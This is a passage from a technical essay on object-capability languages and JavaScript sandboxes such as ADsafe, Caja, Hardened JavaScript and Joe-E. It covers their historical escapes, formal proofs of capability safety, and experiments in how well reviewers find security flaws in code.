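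In return, an approved script ran at full speed, and the code a person read was the code that ran. This suited advertising because a script may pass through several companies before it reaches a page, and each company could run JSLint again. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth point out that a company receiving a script from Caja's translator would have found it hard to confirm that the translation was correct.

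ADsafe also withheld the clock and random numbers from advertisements. Crockford wanted a person who approved an advertisement to be able to trust that it would not behave differently later. He described this as a matter of quality and contracts rather than security, but a reviewer gets much the same benefit from a pure function.

ADsafe's weakness was that JSLint relied on a list of forbidden property names, which could include only the names Crockford knew about. If the page displaying an advertisement had added its own methods to JavaScript's built-in objects, the advertisement could call them. ADsafe's documentation told site owners not to add dangerous ones. Finifter, Weinberger and Barth examined 90 of the 100 most popular sites in the United States, leaving out adult sites. They found that 53 had added properties that an advertisement could reach, and 33 had at least one method that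 an approved advertisement could have used to attack the page. One such method merely returned the last few characters of a string. Their remedy was to require a special prefix on every property name in an advertisement, so that it could reach only the properties meant for it.

ADsafe's own code also had mistakes. In *ADsafety*, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues (2011) built a type checker and applied it to the 1,800-line library behind the `ADSAFE` object. They found missing checks in the library and in JSLint, and some of these gaps let a script escape. Crockford fixed the reported faults but withdrew the claim that two scripts on the same page could not communicate.

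Caja was larger than ADsafe. Google commissioned an outside review of it in 2008, and Politz and colleagues quote the reviewers, who found Caja "hard to review" because no document listed the rules its code had to maintain or showed where the code enforced them. Sites that used Caja to run scripts nobody had read still had to trust its translator and library.

### Where Caja ran and how scripts could escape

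Yahoo launched its application platform with Caja in October 2008 and extended it to My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail that December. Willison (2008), in *Posts tagged caja*, quotes Ben Laurie, one of Caja's designers, saying this gave Caja 275 million users and probably made it the most widely used capability language ever. The figure counts people who used Yahoo's pages, not programmers. Ihab Awad, another designer, recalls in *Google Caja* that Google used it in Apps Script, a service for writing small programs that work with Google's products. The team also demonstrated Caja in Google Wave, a messaging product that Google canceled two days later.

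Over the following decade, the Caja team published security advisories. Several described flaws, with different causes, through which a script could get around all of Caja's restrictions.

Some of Caja's security flaws were in the replacement objects. According to a Caja advisory from July 2009, scripts could call internal functions that Caja used to build these objects, and an earlier fix had failed. Reid (2016) reported in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* that the replacement for a function in one of Google's own libraries did not check its arguments well enough. Each new library that a site wanted to offer its gadgets needed a similar replacement, which could contain similar mistakes.

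Other flaws arose because Caja and the browser interpreted the same text differently. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool* reports that the researcher Michał Bentkowski found that Caja did not recognize variable names written with escape codes, so a script in Google Docs could reach the real `window`. Google's first fix missed another notation, introduced in the 2015 edition of JavaScript. Google fixed that too, but left an old version of Caja running on a demonstration site. Reid's *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* describes a similar fault in Caja's HTML handling. When Caja renamed a forbidden element, the browser could interpret the element's contents differently, letting unfiltered HTML through.

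A browser bug could also undo Caja's protection, even if Caja itself had no mistakes. Mozilla (2015) reported in *Mozilla Foundation Security Advisory 2015-27* that a Firefox bug let scripts add properties to some objects that Caja had locked.

The clearest case of new JavaScript features breaking Caja's security came in 2017. Browsers had added new ways to run a string as code, including an `import` expression. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, called the result a complete breach, because the part of Caja that ran scripts in newer browsers did not account for these features and so could not block them. That part had not always translated scripts first, since newer browsers could provide much of the protection themselves. The team responded by making Caja parse and rewrite every script, so that it would allow only syntax it recognized. As a result, error messages no longer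 gave the correct position in the source code.

By then Google had stopped using Caja in Apps Script. Gupta (2015), in *Google Apps Script*, announced the move to iframes, which made programs faster and let them do more. According to Google's documentation, all scripts had moved by July 6, 2016. The browser itself isolates an iframe, so browser makers can maintain that isolation as they change JavaScript.

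Google archived Caja on January 31, 2021, and stopped fixing security problems in it. In its notice, Google explained that nobody had actively maintained Caja or kept it up to date with research on web security, and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. The notice recommends another Google toolkit, Closure, to people who used Caja to filter HTML and CSS, but it does not name a replacement for running third-party scripts.

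Some programs still contained Caja after that. In August 2021, Tenable's *CVE-2021-32798* (2021) listed a critical flaw in Jupyter Notebook, a popular data analysis tool that relied on an outdated version of Caja. Opening a malicious notebook could run an attacker's code.

### What survived in JavaScript

Some of what Caja had to add from outside is now part of JavaScript. Miller worked with TC39, the committee that writes the language standard, and Awad credits him with `Object.freeze`, which prevents changes to an object's properties. The fifth edition of ECMAScript introduced it in 2009, along with strict mode, a restricted version of the language that programmers can turn on for a file or a function. In strict mode, the two-line example above returns `undefined` instead of the global object, and trying to change a read-only property raises an exception. JavaScript modules now use strict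 mode automatically, but they are still not capability-safe because they can use powerful global objects and change the built-in ones.

Secure ECMAScript, or SES, fills those gaps. It grew out of Caja, and its supporters tried to make its main features part of the standard around 2015. According to Van Cutsem's 2026 lecture *Designing "least-authority" JavaScript apps*, this effort stalled, and the blockchain software company Agoric later renamed it Hardened JavaScript. SES freezes the built-in objects and gives new code no powerful global objects unless the program provides them. Its `harden` function freezes an object along with the functions and other objects attached to it, while `Object.freeze` protects only the object itself. Van Cutsem says current users include Agoric, Salesforce and the device software company Moddable.

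Van Cutsem uses a program that keeps a log of messages to show what Hardened JavaScript does. One module should only write to the log, and another should only read from it. In ordinary JavaScript, the reading module could replace `push` for the whole program or replace the log's own `write` method. Frozen built-in objects prevent the first attack, and calling `harden` on the log prevents the second. But if the log's `read` method returns the original list of messages, the reading module can still erase them, so the programmer has to return a copy. The reading module can also call `write` until the programmer gives it an object that only allows reading.

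JavaScript still has no standard way to give a module its own isolated environment. A proposal called Compartments would provide one, giving each compartment its own global object and a shared set of frozen built-in objects. As of 2026, the proposal is at Stage 1 with TC39, JavaScript's standards committee, meaning the committee has agreed to examine the idea but has not yet agreed to adopt it. Hardened JavaScript already provides compartments to programs that use it.

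LavaMoat applies them to packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. Van Cutsem quotes an estimate by npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, that 97% of the code in a modern web application comes from there. LavaMoat puts each package in its own compartment and gives it only what a policy file lists:

```
"resources": {
  "bob": { "globals": { "console": true } }
}
```

This policy lets the package `bob` print messages and nothing else. If `bob` tries to load `fs`, the library for working with files, the program stops with an error. A reviewer can read the policy to see which packages can access files or the network, then concentrate on those. Demand for such limits is growing, since GitHub published 69% more warnings about malicious packages in 2025 than in 2024.

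LavaMoat can generate the policy from what each package's code appears to need. This saves work, but if a package is already malicious when the policy is generated, the policy may grant the access it needs to do harm. The policy is more useful afterward, when an update that newly needs the network either fails or requires a visible change to the policy. LavaMoat's limits are coarser than Joe-E's. A package with access to `fs` can open any file that the program can, and all code within a package has the same access. Packages can also run scripts during installation, before any compartment exists, so LavaMoat has a separate tool that blocks these scripts unless the programmer approves them.

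### Why a subset needs permanent upkeep

Caja's successors also depend on JavaScript, which keeps changing. Agoric's *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* describes an escape from an earlier sandbox component that worked only in one version of Microsoft's Edge browser, where a bug sometimes made an equality test give the wrong answer. Microsoft confirmed the bug but decided it did not warrant a security disclosure. A browser maker may consider an error minor even when it completely breaks the security of a JavaScript subset.

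New projects also repeat old mistakes. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-43898* (2026) recorded an escape from SandboxJS, a library unrelated to Caja, through a function property that ADsafe had banned by name in 2008. Existing fixes may also not reach everyone who needs them. In a January 2019 discussion listed in Google Groups' *Google Caja Discuss*, a participant wrote that neither Agoric nor Salesforce was likely to put effort into adding its fixes to the original version of SES.

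Any subset of a language that other people continue to develop has the same problem. Whenever they add syntax or a library function, someone has to work out whether it gives code any authority. Until then, the subset should reject it so that it can't open a security hole, as Joe-E's taming list does with new methods and Caja did with new syntax after 2017. ADsafe instead used a list of forbidden names and allowed any name not on it. Even a subset that rejects unfamiliar features can fail when a feature it already allows changes behavior, as happened with locked objects in Firefox, so the maintainers also have to test each new version of the software that runs the code.

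This problem was especially hard for Caja because its scripts ran in other people's browsers, which updated on dates the team did not choose. An organization that runs code on its own servers can wait to install a new version until the subset's maintainers have examined it, but it can't wait long, because new versions also fix security flaws. A reviewer's conclusion that a module cannot reach the network therefore applies only to particular versions of the subset and the software beneath it, and someone has to confirm that it still holds after each update.

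## What can a reviewer establish without reading the whole program?

A reviewer can settle some questions about a program by reading a small part of it if the language's maintainers have kept up with every change to the software beneath it, so that no code can forge a reference or find a source of ambient authority. The designers of these languages first made this argument with short examples, and other researchers have since proved parts of it mathematically.

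### The argument in four steps

Take a reviewer who wants to know whether the invoice module could damage a payroll file.

1. To change the file, the module must use a reference to it or to some object that can change it. This holds only if the language has no ambient authority.
2. The module cannot make such a reference out of a number or a piece of text. This requires a memory-safe language.
3. The module therefore has only the references that other code gives it, those to objects it creates, and any that these objects hand over. This requires private fields to stay private, because otherwise the module could take whatever an object holds.
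4. If none of these references leads to the payroll file, the module cannot change the file, and the reviewer can skip the module's code.

The language guarantees the conditions in steps 1 to 3. Step 4 depends on the program, so the reviewer has to read the code that creates and calls the module. That code determines which references the module gets, and it might also copy the module's results into the payroll file.

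### A log that only grows

Mettler and colleagues illustrate the argument with three pieces of Joe-E code. The first is a log, condensed here:

```
public final class Log {
    private final StringBuilder content = new StringBuilder();
    public void write(String s) { content.append(s); }
}
```

A reviewer needs only these lines to establish that no code can alter or remove an entry, because the text is in a private field and the only method appends text to it.

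The type `String` matters too. It is a final class, so nobody can write a variant of it, and `write` always receives ordinary text. In JavaScript, a function meant to take text can be passed an object instead. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly describe using this to escape from ADsafe, the JavaScript subset for advertisements. ADsafe's library let an advertisement create a page element by naming its type, but refused the name `script`. They passed it an object that JavaScript converted to "div" the first time and "script" the second. The library checked the first conversion and the browser used the second, so the advertisement could run any code in the page. Crockford fixed the fault after they reported it.

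In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire program, not just `Log`, because other code could bypass the class. Code that holds the log could use reflection to take out `content` and erase it. Native code could overwrite the log's memory. Code with no reference to the log could open the file where the program saves it.

Related questions take a little more reading in Joe-E. To confirm that the program logs every network request, a reviewer also reads the component that receives requests. The reviewer can confirm that no other component writes to the log by checking which ones can get a reference to it. This check matters because `write` accepts any text, so a component could add a string that looks like several genuine entries.

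### Money that players cannot create

The next example is a currency for an online game:

```
public final class Purse {
    private long balance;
    private final Currency currency;

    public Purse(Currency c, long n) { currency = c; balance = n; }
    public Purse(Purse p) { currency = p.currency; balance = 0; }

    public void takeFrom(Purse p, long n) {
        if (currency != p.currency || n < 0
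                || n > p.balance || balance + n < 0)
            throw new IllegalArgumentException();
        p.balance -= n;
        balance += n;
    }
    public long getBalance() { return balance; }
}

public final class Currency { }
```

New money can come only from the constructor that takes a `Currency` object. The other constructor makes an empty purse of the same currency as an existing one, and `takeFrom` moves money between purses.

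The reviewer has to check that `takeFrom` cannot create money. If the tests `n < 0` and `balance + n < 0` were both missing, a player could take −100 coins from a friend's purse into an empty one. The empty purse would fall to −100 and the friend would gain 100 coins. The test `n > p.balance` stops a player from taking more than the other purse contains, and `balance + n < 0` also catches totals too large for Java's `long` type, which wrap around to negative numbers. Any player can write `new Currency()`, but this creates a separate currency, and the first test in `takeFrom` keeps its coins out of purses that hold the game's own money.

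The reviewer learns from these two classes that only code with a reference to a `Currency` object can create money in that currency. To conclude that players cannot create the game's money, the reviewer must also find where the game creates its `Currency` and confirm that no player's code receives it. In ordinary Java, neither conclusion follows, because any code could use reflection to change `balance` or copy the `Currency` out of a purse.

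Even in Joe-E, some conditions lie outside both classes. If two threads called `takeFrom` on the same source purse at once, both could pass the balance check before either subtracted the amount. Joe-E's standard distribution avoids this by supporting review only of single-threaded code. Mettler and colleagues also point out that a server could create money by saving the new balance of one purse but not the other. The code that saves the game is therefore part of the trusted computing base for this property.

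### A plug-in that nobody has to read

The third example is an image viewer that accepts plug-ins for new file formats. Each plug-in must implement this interface:

```
public interface Decoder extends Immutable {
    byte[][][] decode(byte[] imageData);
}
```

`decode` receives the contents of an image file and returns each pixel's color values. The reviewer reads the decoder's interface and the viewer's code that uses it, but not the plug-in itself. This differs from the log and the purse, where the reviewer reads a class and ignores the code that uses it.

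The viewer passes the plug-in an array of bytes and no capability, so the plug-in cannot reach the network or the file system. It also has nowhere to keep information between calls, because the verifier enforces `Immutable` and Joe-E allows no mutable static fields. A plug-in that decodes a private photograph therefore cannot hide part of it in the next picture it decodes.

Mettler and colleagues conclude that a malicious plug-in can at worst decode its image incorrectly. Their conclusion does not cover computing time and memory, which Joe-E does not limit, so a plug-in could run forever. It could also overwrite the array it receives, since Java arrays are always mutable. A viewer that needs the original bytes afterward should pass a copy.

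The conclusion also requires the viewer to use plug-ins only through this interface. If the viewer passed each plug-in a folder for its settings, the plug-in could store images there. In ordinary Java, the interface would limit very little, because nothing would enforce the `Immutable` marker and a plug-in could keep images in a static field or open a network connection by itself.

### Following the references

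For larger programs, a reviewer can draw a graph with a node for each object and an arrow for each field that refers to another object. The reviewer then follows the arrows from the variables that a piece of code can use. The code's authority at that moment is limited to the objects on these paths.

This limit is often much too high. Every purse in the game has a field that refers to the `Currency` object, so the graph has a path from each player through a purse to the power to create money. Players don't have this power, because `Purse` never hands out its `Currency` or uses it to add money for a player. Mettler and colleagues call the graph "very conservative" for this reason. They suggest starting with it and then reading the classes along any worrying path. Reading `Purse` once lets the reviewer rule out the path to `Currency` for every player.

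The graph also changes as the program runs, because objects pass each other references. Unless two groups of objects start out completely disconnected, the reviewer has to work out from the code which references objects could receive later.

*CallE* (2019) criticizes object capabilities because several variables can refer to the same object, and working out which ones do can be complicated. It presents a rival approach in which programmers declare which kinds of effect each method may have, and a type checker verifies the declarations without tracing objects. But programmers have to define these effects in advance, whereas a running program can create new capabilities, such as one for a file that the user has just chosen.

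### Signatures as policies

In a typed language, method signatures help the reviewer with this tracing. A Joe-E method gets capabilities only through its arguments and its own object, so its signature works as a security policy, as the decoder's does. *Capabilities* (2018) formalizes this reasoning by showing that ordinary type checking can bound an expression's effects based on the capabilities it can access.

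How much a reviewer learns depends on the types. `String` is final, so a `String` argument is always just text. An argument of a non-final type may be an instance of a subclass that somebody else wrote, with different behavior and more authority. Java's `Runnable` interface requires only a `run` method, which could do anything from printing a line to deleting a folder, so a method that takes a `Runnable` might receive almost any authority.

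Mettler and colleagues describe two remedies. A class's programmer can keep its constructors private to a package, Java's unit for grouping classes, and provide separate methods for creating objects. Outside code can then use the class but not extend it, so the reviewer has a fixed set of subclasses to read. Alternatively, each type's documentation can state an upper limit on the authority its objects give, and reviewers can check every subclass against this limit. Joe-E's `File` type, for instance, gives access to one file, or to one folder and its contents. The compiler does not check such limits, so one careless subclass can make many signatures misleading.

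Reviewers can also rely on where an object came from. If the code they are reading creates the object, they know its exact class, whatever the type of the variable that holds it.

### Attenuation and facets

A reviewer's conclusions are stronger when each component holds a narrow capability. Any programmer can attenuate a capability by wrapping it in an object that passes on only some requests, but writing wrappers is extra work, and programmers in a hurry will pass the whole object. Mettler and colleagues recommend that the author of a class provide the narrow versions in advance. They call these versions facets, and illustrate them with a queue, adapted here to hold customers' orders:

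```
class OrderQueue {
    Order removeNext() { ... }
    void add(Order order) { ... }
    Inbox inbox() {
        return new Inbox() {
            public void submit(Order order) { add(order); }
        };
    }
}
```

The `inbox` method returns an object that can add items to the queue but not remove them or look at those already there. If a web form only submits orders, the program can give it `orders.inbox()` instead of `orders`. The reviewer then knows, without reading the form's code, that the form cannot read or delete other customers' orders.

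The facet holds a reference to the whole queue, so the graph of references would again overestimate the form's authority. To get the tighter limit, the reviewer has to read `inbox`, but only once for all the components that use it.

### When one client misbehaves

Many components may share an object, and some of them may be faulty or hostile. The usual methods of checking a program one part at a time assume that every component that uses an object follows the object's documented rules. A reviewer who relies on this assumption has to check all of those components, which is impossible if strangers will write some of them later.

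Mettler and colleagues therefore adopt a property from Miller's thesis called defensive consistency. A defensively consistent object keeps serving well-behaved clients correctly even when other clients misbehave, but it need not serve the misbehaving clients correctly. `Purse`, for example, throws an exception when a player asks for a negative amount, and everyone else's balance stays correct. If `takeFrom` relied on its callers to pass valid amounts, a reviewer of one honest player's code would have to read all the other players' code as well.

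A programmer can easily lose this property by accident. Suppose a class keeps the names of a document's signers in a private array and has a method that returns the array. Any caller can replace a name in it, and every later caller will see the false one. In Java, the method has to return a copy to prevent this. Joe-E programmers can store the names in an `ImmutableArray` and return that directly, so the reviewer can see from the field's type that no caller can change the list.

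### What researchers have proved

The examples are convincing for twenty lines of code, but they don't show that the reasoning holds for every program in a language. In 2010, Maffeis and colleagues gave precise definitions for part of it. They treated authority as a set of actions, each of which reads or writes one location in memory. Suppose one piece of code, *t*, runs to completion and another, *u*, will run later. They required two things of a safe language:

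- If *t* writes to nothing that *u* has authority to read, then *u*'s authority stays the same.
- If *t* does write to something that *u* can read, then auth′(*u*) ⊆ auth(*u*) ∪ auth(*t*) ∪ *new*.

Here auth(*u*) is *u*'s authority before *t* runs, auth′(*u*) is its authority afterward, and *new* contains the actions on memory that the program allocates while *t* runs. So *t* can give *u* its own authority or access to the new memory, but it cannot create authority over existing objects that neither *t* nor *u* had.

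They proved that these rules isolate the scripts on a web page from one another. If no script starts with authority to write anything a later script may read, and none has authority over a forbidden location, then no script will interfere with a later one or access a forbidden location. They also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Cajita, the core of Caja, follows the rules. The proofs assume that scripts run one after another and that the language is deterministic, and they do not cover the translation of fuller JavaScript into Cajita.

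This approach relies on the graph of references and inherits its overestimates. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (2016), demonstrated the problem with a ticket dispenser, which in JavaScript looks roughly like this:

```
function dispenser(attacker) {
    var next = 0;
    attacker(function () { var t = next; next += 2; return t; });
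    return next;
}
```

The attacker's code receives a function that returns the next ticket number and raises the counter, `next`, by two. If the program finishes, `next` should be even and no lower than zero, because the attacker can change it only by taking tickets. The rules about references are not enough to prove this. The attacker has a reference to the function, and the function has a reference to `next`, so by those rules alone the attacker could write any value to `next`.

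Devriese and colleagues then imagined adding an operation called `deepInspect`, which returns every reference that an object or function holds. A language with this operation could still obey the rules about references, yet the attacker could use it to reach the counter and set it to 7. Obeying the rules is therefore not enough to make a language capability-safe. The language must also keep private state private, as step 3 of the argument requires.

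Their own theorem takes the behavior of objects into account. Someone chooses a rule about effects, such as "print only capital letters", and checks that every capability given to the unknown code obeys it. The theorem guarantees that the code will then obey the rule, whatever it does with those capabilities. This is close to what a reviewer needs, because they can read the wrappers instead of the code that receives them. The rule must permit doing nothing and doing any two permitted things in a row, because no choice of capabilities can prevent either.

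One of their examples shows how easily a wrapper can fail. Two scripts share a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest item first. One script may only add items and the other may only remove them. If the stack accepted functions as items, the first script could add its own `push` function, and the second could remove that function and use it to add items. So their stack accepts only simple values such as numbers and text. The proof covers a small model of JavaScript without exceptions or prototypes, and does not guarantee that unknown code will finish.

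Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, made it possible to prove a wrapper correct once and reuse the result in proofs about programs that use it. Their simplest wrapper gives read-only access to a location in memory. They proved that it is safe to share with unknown code as long as the location only ever holds values that are safe to share. A number is safe, but if the location holds a list that the rest of the program relies on, the unknown code can get the list through the wrapper and change it. The message log in Van Cutsem's lecture had this fault when its `read` method returned the original list.

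Swasey and colleagues proved similar results for more elaborate wrappers, such as the caretaker, a forwarding object that its owner can switch off, and the membrane, which also wraps everything that passes through it. If a program exchanges only safe values with unknown code, that code cannot make the program's internal checks fail, even with several threads running. They verified all of this with a proof checker called Coq. But the proofs concern a small model language, and they found writing them by hand tedious. They also warn that programmers may use the wrappers incorrectly.

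More recent work deals with particular calls to unknown code. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, use a shop that asks a buyer to pay:

```
oldBalance = account.balance
buyer.pay(account, price)
if (account.balance == oldBalance + price)
    send(buyer, item)
```

A shop passes its account to a buyer's `pay` method, but the shop's programmer doesn't know what that method does. Anyone with the account can deposit money, but withdrawing money also requires a separate object, the key. Drossopoulou and colleagues prove that the call cannot lower the balance if the buyer cannot reach the key before the call and the shop's module neither leaks keys nor allows withdrawals without them.

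They compare versions of the module with the same `transfer` method, which checks the key before withdrawing money. In the good version, nobody can change an account's key once it has one. In the bad version, anyone can replace it, so a thief needs only three lines:

```
k = new Key
account.set(k)
account.transfer(thief, k, 1000)
```

A reviewer who read only `transfer` would approve both versions. Local review therefore has to cover every method that can change the state a property depends on, which here means the whole module. Their verification technique rejects the bad version. They proved it sound for a small single-threaded language that is similar to Joe-E and has no inheritance or exceptions, and they checked the shop example in Coq.

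A reviewer has to choose the right property as well as establish it. This proof establishes only that the balance does not fall, and the shop as written can still lose goods. Suppose a buyer orders an item for 10 coins and, when the shop calls `pay`, orders a second item at the same price before paying anything. The buyer then pays 10 coins for the second order and nothing for the first. Both checks succeed because they compare against the same starting balance, so the shop sends two items for the price of one.

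Other researchers have proved similar theorems for processors that enforce capabilities in hardware. *Cerisier* (2026) builds on a proof that arbitrary machine code on such a processor cannot exceed the authority of the capabilities it can access. *Griotte* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to unknown code running in separate compartments under an operating system. These results support the argument for local review, but they do not certify any particular tool, because none of them covers the full language, library and compiler that a programmer would use.

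### How well the program divides authority

Each of these conclusions depends on particular code not having a particular reference. A capability-safe language lets programmers withhold references but does not force them to. Passing a capability through five layers of method calls is tedious, so a programmer may put the files, the network connection and the database into one object called `Context` and give it to every method. The program will still pass the verifier, but every module can reach every resource, and the reviewer has to read nearly as much as in ordinary Java.

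Less extreme design choices also affect how much a reviewer has to read. Suppose 30 modules in a billing program use the customer database, and a reviewer wants to know which of them could delete a customer. If all 30 hold the full database connection, the reviewer has to read all 30. If 28 hold a read-only facet instead, the reviewer has to read only the facet and the other two modules. Both versions of the program could behave identically for users and pass the same tests.

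Some authority cannot be divided further. A backup program has to read every file, and a payment module has to move money. A wrapper can cap each payment or restrict where the money goes, but the reviewer still has to read the module to check whether it makes the right payments within those limits.

Modules that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One module may read customer records but have no network connection, while another has a connection but no access to the records. If both hold a reference to the same editable list, the first can put records there for the second to send. A reviewer who checks only each module's access to files and the network will miss this, so the graph has to include ordinary shared objects.

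Frameworks can make some of these decisions for programmers. Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner's *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications* (2010) describes a framework that requires web applications to consist of isolated components written in an object-capability language, and gives each component only limited interfaces. Mettler's doctoral dissertation, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, calls a system "reviewably secure" if an experienced programmer with the source code can easily verify its security. By this definition, a program full of `Context` parameters is not reviewably secure, even if it is written in Joe-E. But a reviewer can see the problem in the first few signatures and send the program back without reading the rest.

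## Have reviews of real programs supported the argument?

Proofs about small model languages cannot show how well a person will review a real program, and there is little evidence on that question. In 2002, two researchers reviewed a web browser written in E. Joe-E's designers described two sizable programs of their own. The most detailed observations of reviewers at work come from an experiment with a voting program, which was written in a restricted form of Python that was not capability-safe.

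### A browser that distrusts its own renderer

The renderer is the part of a web browser that turns a page's source text into what appears on the screen. It is complicated and constantly handles material from strangers, so attackers often look for bugs that let them take it over. Marc Stiegler, E's most prolific user, led the development of a browser meant to stay safe even if that happened. DARPA, the US defense research agency, paid for the browser, which became known as the DarpaBrowser. According to Stiegler and Miller's final report, *A Capability Based Client* (2002), it was to accept interchangeable renderers, some possibly malicious, and keep them from harming the browser or the computer.

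DARPA also sponsored a security review, which David Wagner and Dean Tribble published as *A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture* (2002). They asked whether a renderer written by an attacker could get more power than the browser was designed to give it. The flaws they found included the unsafe Java library methods that E's taming list allowed by accident. Even so, their overall verdict was favorable. They thought confining a malicious renderer was at or beyond the state of the art in security, and that E was a promising way to build boundaries between pieces of software that distrust each other.

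The review supports the argument in one respect, because Wagner and Tribble found serious faults where a reviewer should expect them. The faults were in the taming list, which is part of the trusted computing base for every E program. But E's designers had already gone through the list and missed them, and a reviewer who trusted the list and read only the browser's code would have reached a false conclusion.

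Tribble also had ties to E. Miller lists Tribble as a co-author of earlier papers on E and thanks Tribble for helping to keep the language's development going. Wagner later helped design Joe-E. Nobody reviewed a version of the same browser in ordinary Java, so the review can't show how much reading E saved.

A developer of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, later questioned the goal in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*. The developer pointed out that defending an honest page against a compromised renderer makes the browser's privileged part as complex as the renderer, and was unsure how much security this added. This is a criticism of the goal more than of E, but it applies to any attempt to shrink the code a reviewer must read. If the trusted part has to check a complicated component's work, it may need to do much of that work itself, and the reviewer has to read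 all of the trusted part's code.

### A web server that relies on Joe-E's rules

Mettler and colleagues evaluated Joe-E mainly by building programs with it. The larger of the two they describe, the Waterken server, can run web applications from owners who distrust one another in a single Java process. Excluding blank lines and comments, the server has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java, nearly a quarter of the code, can break any of Joe-E's guarantees, so it needs the same careful review as other Java code.

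Joe-E by itself supports review only of programs that run in one thread, on one machine, and lose their data when they stop. Waterken applications don't have these limits, but a reviewer must still be able to read them as if they did. Waterken assigns each object to a group called a vat. Different vats can run simultaneously, but each handles one request at a time and queues the rest, so a reviewer can read the `Purse` class as single-threaded code.

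Saving data is harder, because the server must never save one purse's new balance without the other's. After each request, Waterken searches every object the application could reach and saves those that changed. If it can't save them all, it discards the changes and reloads the vat's last saved state.

This works only if the search finds every change. An ordinary Java application could keep data in a static field, write directly to a file, or use reflection to tamper with the objects that do the saving. Joe-E forbids all three, so a reviewer of the saving code does not have to check the applications for them.

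One more kind of mistake was possible. Code inside the server uses stored objects by passing a transaction, an object with a method to run, to the component that does the saving. Here is a faulty transaction in simplified form:

```
class Keeper implements Transaction {
    private Purse kept;
    public void run(Purse p) { kept = p; }
}
```

This transaction keeps a reference to a purse after the request ends. If code later uses `kept` to change the balance, nothing will prompt the saving component to check that purse again, so the new balance may never reach the disk.

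A cautious reviewer would normally have to read every transaction to rule this out. Mettler and colleagues instead required every transaction, and anything it returns, to be `Immutable`. The verifier then rejects `Keeper`, because `kept` is not final and a `Purse` can change. All the code in Waterken that uses the saving component passes this check, so a reviewer of that component can skip the code that calls it. This is the clearest case Joe-E's designers report of the language replacing specific reading that a reviewer would otherwise have to do.

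Waterken also uses Joe-E's determinism to decide when a browser can reuse an old copy of a page. The server labels each page with a hash, a short code computed from the application's program text and all the stored data it read while producing the page. If the program and data stay the same, so does the label, and the page must too, because a deterministic application has no other inputs, such as the clock, that could alter it. The server can then tell the browser to reuse its copy without producing the page again. The server also cancels any request to view a page if handling it would change stored data, so reusing a copy cannot skip such a change.

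In an ordinary Java web application, someone has to check each kind of page for hidden inputs before letting browsers reuse it. Mettler and colleagues say this analysis is difficult enough that developers sometimes turn reuse off. Waterken can leave reuse on for every application without anyone checking the application's code for hidden inputs.

These are real savings, but the language's designers also built the server, picked the examples and judged the result. They did not measure how long a review took or ask an outsider to attempt one. They report that Joe-E's restrictions were not a serious problem in their own programs, but they already knew how to divide a program's authority. The server's 13,000 lines of Joe-E also need review, because the applications depend on them.

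### The HTML parser

The second program was the HTML parsing library of more than 10,000 lines that the Joe-E team converted from Java. The conversion is some evidence that programmers can convert existing code of a useful size to Joe-E.

A parser is close to the easiest case, though. It takes text and returns a description of the page's structure, so it doesn't need files, a network connection or the time of day. Its programmers could remove nearly all of its authority and it would still do everything it was meant to do. A program that makes backups or sends payments would gain much less from the same approach.

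Here too, the language's designers reported the result themselves and did not try it out on independent reviewers.

### Bugs planted in a voting program

Even in a capability-safe language, someone has to read the trusted computing base and find its flaws. Ka-Ping Yee and Wagner tested how well experts do this as part of the work for Yee's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Building Reliable Voting Machine Software* (2007).

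Yee wrote Pvote, a program that shows a ballot to a voter and records the voter's choices. Election officials prepare the ballot's pictures and sounds in advance, so the voting machine needs only a small program to present them and respond to the voter. Pvote has 460 lines of code and supports touchscreens, audio, and input devices for people with disabilities. Yee estimated that preparing the ballot in advance makes the critical voting software 10 to 100 times smaller than in the voting machines of the time.

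Yee wrote Pvote in Pthin, a small, deterministic subset of Python. Pthin gives a reviewer fewer language features to think about, but it is not an object-capability language, so the reviewer cannot infer a module's authority from the references the module holds.

Yee invited several security experts, including Mark Miller, to review Pvote. They found no bugs in the genuine version. In another part of the review, they received a version in which Yee and Wagner had planted three bugs, one meant to be easy to find, one of medium difficulty and one hard.

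The reviewers had a lot of help. According to a message from Wagner reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they knew that the code contained at least one bug in a marked 100-line region of a single file, `Navigator.py`. They also had a detailed document explaining why Yee and Wagner believed the original program was secure, and they could ask the two of them questions as they worked.

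Yee and Wagner wanted to imitate an attack by an insider, such as a programmer at a company that makes voting machines. They warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer some questions truthfully, such as how Python works, because the reviewers could have settled these mechanically or from an independent source. The reviewers still had to be suspicious of any claim about what the code was meant to do.

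Running the program would not necessarily have helped. Before an election, officials usually cast some trial ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. Wagner explains that he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this test would miss. A few ordinary ballots would not trigger a fault that appears only after an unusual series of choices.

The reviewers spent about 20 hours on the task in total. One found the easy and medium bugs in about 70 minutes. Others found only the easy bug, and nobody found the hard one.

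That is one hour of an expert's time for every five lines in the region. At the same rate, reviewing the 3,000-line invoice module would take 600 hours, and the reviewers could still miss something. The rate is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since most are not hidden as carefully as a planted bug. But few reviewers are told that a fault exists, let alone which 100 lines to search.

The reviewers mentioned fatigue and the effect of trusting the author. Yee and Wagner had told them to be suspicious, but it is hard to stay suspicious for hours when a respected colleague wrote the code and the rest of the program is visibly careful. Wagner stresses that the program was designed for security and that he and Yee added the bugs afterward, so it was not written to deceive from the start.

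Three bugs and a handful of reviewers are too few to estimate a general rate of detection. The experiment still weakens the review's other result, that experts found nothing wrong in the genuine Pvote, because some of those experts missed at least one of the three bugs.

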